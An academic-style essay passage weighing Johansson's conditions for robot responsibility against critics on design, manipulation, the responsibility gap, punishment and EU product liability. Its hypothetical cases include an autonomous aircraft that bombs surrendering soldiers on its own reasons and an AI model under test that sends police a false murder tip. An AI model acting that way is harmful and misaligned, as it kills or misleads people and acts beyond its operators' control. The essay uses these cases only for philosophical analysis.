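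Johansson also uses the word "autonomy", but the complaint has less force against her. She asks about the kind of freedom that a court assumes, and Tollon himself acknowledges that there are less loaded accounts of autonomy, such as the ability to govern oneself or to act without coercion or manipulation. Her qualification "with respect to norms" also excludes the drone, which could fly by itself but could not decide whom it was permissible to kill.

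Johnson has another argument that doesn't depend on determinism. She argues that future computers will still be products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently they behave. Their designers will have given them whatever purposes they have. This is the design objection, and it would apply to the weighing robot because somebody built it to weigh.

Floridi and Sanders question how much a designer determines. Teams write software, often using ready-made components of uncertain origin, and other people then maintain it for years. Some programs are generated by other programs. There may therefore be no clear intention behind a particular act of a robot. This is a good reason not to treat every act of a robot as its designer's, but it doesn't make the act the robot's own. Nobody intends a lift to stop between floors, yet nobody regards a lift that does so as the source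 of its own movements.

Thomas Powers, whom Behdadi and Munthe quote, compares a robot to a child. Parents supply the child's DNA, which is roughly its hardware and software, and upbringing adds more instructions from outside. If such a history prevents a robot from being the source of its actions, it should prevent people too. Behdadi and Munthe list Johansson's 2010 article among the works that support this argument. They conclude that it is hard to define independence loosely enough to include humans while still excluding every possible machine.

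They think the best remaining strategy for Johnson's side is to argue that independence requires moral competence, which people might have and machines might lack. Autonomy with respect to norms looks like such a requirement. It gives a reason to treat adults differently from the fixed robot, although both have a history they didn't choose. But it doesn't exclude something just for being a machine, so it would be of limited use to Johnson.

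### Whether history matters

Hakli and Mäkelä answer the comparison with children by arguing that responsibility depends partly on how an agent came by its capacities and values. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values, but they think the robot still might not be responsible.

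Johansson takes this idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines two colleagues. Ann works twelve hours a day at philosophy and loves it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean has Beth secretly brainwashed to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and would defend her new life just as well if she reflected on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their present psychologies don't differ in any relevant way.

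Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is more like Beth. They accept that genes and upbringing may determine what people are like, but argue that the kind of determination matters and that engineering is too close to manipulation. Beth had values of her own for the brainwashers to destroy, while a new robot has none. Mele addresses this difference with the case of a devil who creates someone with certain values already in place. If she can't shed these values and didn't arrange this herself, they are compelled, even though the devil didn't override any earlier values.

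Hakli and Mäkelä think that learning doesn't make a robot free either. A robot that learns by reinforcement needs a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour so that it can improve. Without such an objective, it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. They treat the reward function as something like a basic desire that engineers chose, that the robot apparently can't give up, and that underlies whatever it learns later.

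This is the most serious challenge to Johansson, because it would apply even to a robot that met her condition perfectly. Its weak point is that if unchosen, permanent desires undermine a robot's responsibility, they seem to undermine ours too. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compelled value needn't be an agent, so evolution could compel values just as an engineer could. Babies are born wanting food and company and disliking pain, and most people never lose these attitudes.

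Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that people can at least shed the values that matter. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's outlook, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends up as a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change like this. But they have already granted the robot the ability to reflect on its values and adopt those it finds best supported by reasons. If it has that ability, it's unclear why it couldn't do what the mercenary did. If it can't, it lacks a capacity, and that lack, rather than its history, disqualifies it. It is also debatable whether a reward function is a desire of the robot's, since engineers can use one to adjust a program during training and then remove it, and the robot will go on working.

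Johansson could also reply that courts give less weight than Mele does to how people came by their values. In 1976, an American jury convicted Patricia Hearst of bank robbery, although her lawyers argued that her kidnappers had brainwashed her. But many people thought the verdict unjust, and President Carter later shortened her sentence. So the practice Johansson relies on isn't entirely settled on how to treat manipulation. It also offers little guidance on a defendant whose makers chose her values before she existed, because no court has tried one.

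## Who is responsible when a robot does harm

A robot that fails Johansson's conditions can still hurt somebody, and people naturally look for a person to blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that if the robot learns, there may be no such person.

Matthias argues that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, he thinks, the operating manual determines who had control. It specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to do that.

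One of Matthias's examples of a learning machine is a lift system in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a bad command. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so no one at the factory could have predicted the delay. The delay needn't be a programming mistake either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will be short on average, but that wouldn't settle who is responsible for this delay.

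People can easily accept some harms that are nobody's fault. Matthias mentions a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm, because her signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias worried about these gaps because he expected them to multiply as people came to depend on learning machines.

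But unpredictability alone doesn't seem enough to create a responsibility gap. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that if you use equipment that you know is dangerous and that runs on a randomising algorithm, you are responsible for the harm it does, even though you couldn't have predicted it. He concludes that a machine threatens human responsibility only if it is an agent in some substantial sense.

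### The surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, which Johansson's 2011 thesis cites, Sparrow (2007) describes an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the aircraft does it.

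The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. Sparrow's main point is that an autonomous machine can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

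Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target. If the aircraft really chooses its own, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, so she would be held responsible for a decision she didn't control.

That leaves the machine. Sparrow thinks that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. Locking up the aircraft or destroying it would not satisfy a dead soldier's family unless the aircraft suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will. If one did, sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier, and the army would lose its reason for building it.

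Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because we owe it even to our enemies that somebody can answer for their deaths. He compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes decisions that his commander doesn't control but is too young to bear the blame for them. Robots may similarly be too independent for us to blame their users, but not developed enough to be blamed themselves.

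The comparison also reveals a weakness in Sparrow's claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. When armed children kill, most of us would first blame the adults who armed them. If a general sent a unit he knew to be murderous to accept a surrender, we would blame both him and the soldiers for any murders that followed.

### What Johansson's view would change

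Johansson's abstracts don't mention a responsibility gap. Her 2010 proposal about the moral Turing test relates to it only indirectly, as does her view, reported by KTH, that it is time to start examining whether advanced robots should be accountable for their actions. In Paper II of *Autonomous Systems in Society and War*, she argues that replacing soldiers with robots on a large scale would substantially undermine the justification for killing in war. She also asks whether robots, which have no lives to lose, have any right to kill human soldiers. The discussion of the gap below is inferred from her two conditions.

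Sparrow's description of the aircraft doesn't settle whether it meets the conditions for blame. It knew that the soldiers were surrendering, but it may not have understood why that mattered. An examiner could ask whether it would still have attacked if guarding prisoners took no resources, or if the soldiers had belonged to its own side. The other condition is autonomy with respect to norms. If the aircraft understood the rule against killing people who surrender, and could have held its fire because of that rule, it is a candidate for blame. It might still have an excuse, as a human pilot might.

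If the aircraft does not qualify as an agent, people may still be responsible for the harm. The manufacturer may have skipped some tests, or the officer may have sent the aircraft where she knew the enemy was about to surrender. But everyone may have taken reasonable care, in which case there is still no one to hold responsible.

The learning robot on the hospital ward, which accepts a doctor's spoken order as a signature, could leave a similar gap if it obeyed a doctor in a television drama. It can't decide how much signatures matter, so it isn't a candidate for blame. On Johansson's view, nobody would be to blame if the robot's makers had tested it as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect.

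Johansson's view would make Sparrow's middle ground smaller without removing it. Sparrow thinks a machine must be able to suffer before it can be responsible, while Johansson requires only that it understand and act freely by the standards we apply to people. That would make some sophisticated robots responsible, but a machine that is unpredictable and doesn't understand what it is doing would remain in the middle ground.

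### Punishing a robot

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* answers Sparrow by denying that responsibility requires suffering. It proposes that engineers give military robots "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an act as wrong and how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise its future choices. Even if this state didn't hurt, a robot that had it could acknowledge a wrong and tell its critics how it was changing, which is much of what we want when we blame people.

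Johansson argues that disabling such a robot could also serve several purposes of punishment, such as expressing condemnation and restoring trust. She concedes that this may not strictly be punishment, since punishment by definition harms someone. But she argues that if we want to harm wrongdoers because painful guilt improves people, we should be pleased to have a robot that improves without pain, and that if we simply enjoy seeing wrongdoers suffer, the fault is in us.

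This is too quick to dismiss people who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not anyone benefits or enjoys it. The philosopher John Danaher thinks most of us have this attitude. He predicts a "retribution gap", in which people badly want to punish someone for a death a robot caused, but nobody is a suitable target.

The essay replies that people may be quite willing to punish robots. It cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly insisted that the players had found too few items to win. In a survey afterwards, 65% of the players thought Robovie was at least somewhat accountable, whereas none thought a vending machine would be. But being annoyed with a robot for a dishonest ruling in a game is quite different from wanting justice for a massacre.

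The essay also raises a difficulty for its own argument, because engineers could make a robot revise its behaviour as soon as we tell it that it has done wrong. Nobody would then need to punish the robot, and blaming it would begin to resemble reporting a fault.

Johansson could reply that she claims only that robots can be responsible, which doesn't commit her to punishing them. We blame people who are dead, and a court can convict someone without imposing a sentence. The reply works if blaming is mainly judging what someone did, but less well if the target has to be able to mind being blamed, because a robot without feelings couldn't.

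### Letting the makers off

A more practical objection is that companies and armies would welcome having a robot to blame. Hellström (2012), in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, describes experiments suggesting that people would accept this. In a study by Friedman and Millett, 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. Kim and Hinds found that people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked a human to confirm. A manufacturer could therefore escape some blame by making its product seem more independent. Hellström wants designers to use such findings to control people's tendency to blame robots.

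Matthias now also thinks that closing the responsibility gap means tackling powerful companies like Google and Apple, along with rich people who can afford to ignore the rules (reported in the Irish Times, 2023). Danaher, by contrast, fears that people who get no satisfaction from punishing a robot may scapegoat innocent programmers.

Johansson's best reply is that there isn't a fixed amount of blame to divide. If a hospital knowingly hires a nurse who stole morphine in her last job, and she steals more, her guilt doesn't reduce the hospital's. The hospital would be in the same position if it bought a robot with a record of reckless decisions.

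In practice, the company's lawyers would still argue that the robot's guilt excuses the company. They would also have an incentive to call an unreliable machine a moral agent. So if we adopted Johansson's criteria, it would be unwise to let a manufacturer decide whether its own robot met them.

### Shared, supervised or human responsibility

In *Sharing moral responsibility with robots*, Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson treat responsibility as a means of regulating behaviour. They argue that it comes in degrees and that a whole system of people and machines shares it. Producers must make sure a machine works properly in reasonably foreseeable circumstances. Since nobody can test it in every situation, safety measures must also limit the damage when it fails.

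Some others are also willing to call a machine responsible because of how it performs, but their reason differs from Johansson's. They are interested in what the practice of assigning responsibility achieves. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether, on accounts of this kind, we should also hold infants responsible whenever that would be socially useful. Johansson doesn't have this problem, because an infant can't give reasons that show understanding.

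Nyholm regards robots as collaborators under human supervision. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and she is ready to step in with orders. We would hold the adult responsible. He thinks military robots are in the child's position, because officers set the robots' goals and can stop using them, and engineers update them when the officers are dissatisfied. It is then difficult to decide which people are most responsible, and Nyholm would ask who can stop the robot, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works.

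Nyholm is closer to Johansson than this may suggest. He reserves the term "responsible agency" for agents that can understand criticism of their actions and either defend those actions or change them. He denies that self-driving cars have it, because they can't discuss their reasons. A robot that could discuss its reasons would meet much of Johansson's standard.

Nyholm's answer to Sparrow works only if people actually supervise the robots. Sparrow expects fighting to become too fast for people to approve each attack, and Johansson's overworked drone operator hands decisions to the machine for much the same reason. An officer who withdraws the aircraft after it has bombed the surrendering soldiers may save the next column, but she didn't control the first attack. She may be responsible for using the aircraft at all, which is a different charge from murdering prisoners. Nyholm accepts that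 there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of their robots.

Deborah Johnson, whose case against machine agency came up earlier, wrote *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents* with Noorman (2014). They start from the position that humans are and always should be responsible for what machines do. People decide what to build and where to let it operate, even if they can't predict everything it will do. If we ever come to think that nobody is responsible, they argue, it will be because we chose to stop holding people to account. They prefer to assign responsibilities while a technology is still at an early stage. For example, a recorder in a self-driving car can help show after an accident what the driver did and what the car did.

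Johnson and Noorman warn against concluding that a machine is responsible, or that people are less responsible, because the machine is autonomous in the engineers' sense of operating without human help. Johansson can agree, since her condition demands much more than that. She and they would disagree about a robot that met her condition, because Johnson and Noorman start from human responsibility, whereas Johansson would examine the robot before deciding. Until some robot meets it, however, she has no reason to object to their policy.

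Behdadi and Munthe want to ask how far we should include machines in the practices that normally presuppose moral agency, such as holding one another responsible, instead of asking what moral agency requires. The answer would depend on how valuable a machine's task is, what harm the machine might do, and how including it would affect the rest of society. We might treat an advanced robot somewhat like a growing child, giving it more responsibility as it develops. Behdadi's later thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency* (2023), takes the same approach to animals.

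They share Johansson's interest in practice and say her argument about outward signs can still be useful in the new debate. But she applies our present standards to robots, while they ask what the standards should be. Their approach has an advantage where present practice gives no clear answer, such as when a defendant's makers chose her values.

It also faces what they call the demarcation problem. Any criterion may either exclude some people who belong in the practice or let in machines that don't. And even if nobody uses the word "agent", it is hard to see how we could decide whether to blame the ward robot without asking Johansson's questions about whether it understood what it was doing and could have done otherwise.

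### Who answers for harm today

Courts can order compensation without settling any of this, because the law can make someone pay who isn't to blame. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it wasn't careless. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

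This removes much of the excuse that Matthias gave the lift manufacturer, although the executive would still get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A patient given an overdose by the ward robot would have a better claim. She would normally have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The hospital might separately be liable for negligence under national law. Johansson doesn't discuss the directive, but her conditions would make no difference to the patient's claim, because even a robot that fully understood its mistake would owe nothing and have no money to compensate her.

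Some harms don't involve a defective product that anyone has bought. Suppose a company is testing an AI model, and the model sends a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. If the company takes weeks to notice, the police will complain to the company, not the model. The example is not Johansson's, but under her criteria we would also ask whether the model understood that a false tip could put an innocent person under suspicion, and whether it could have decided not to send one for that reason. Even if both answers were yes, the police would still complain to the company about the delay, because it was the company's job to notice what its model was doing.
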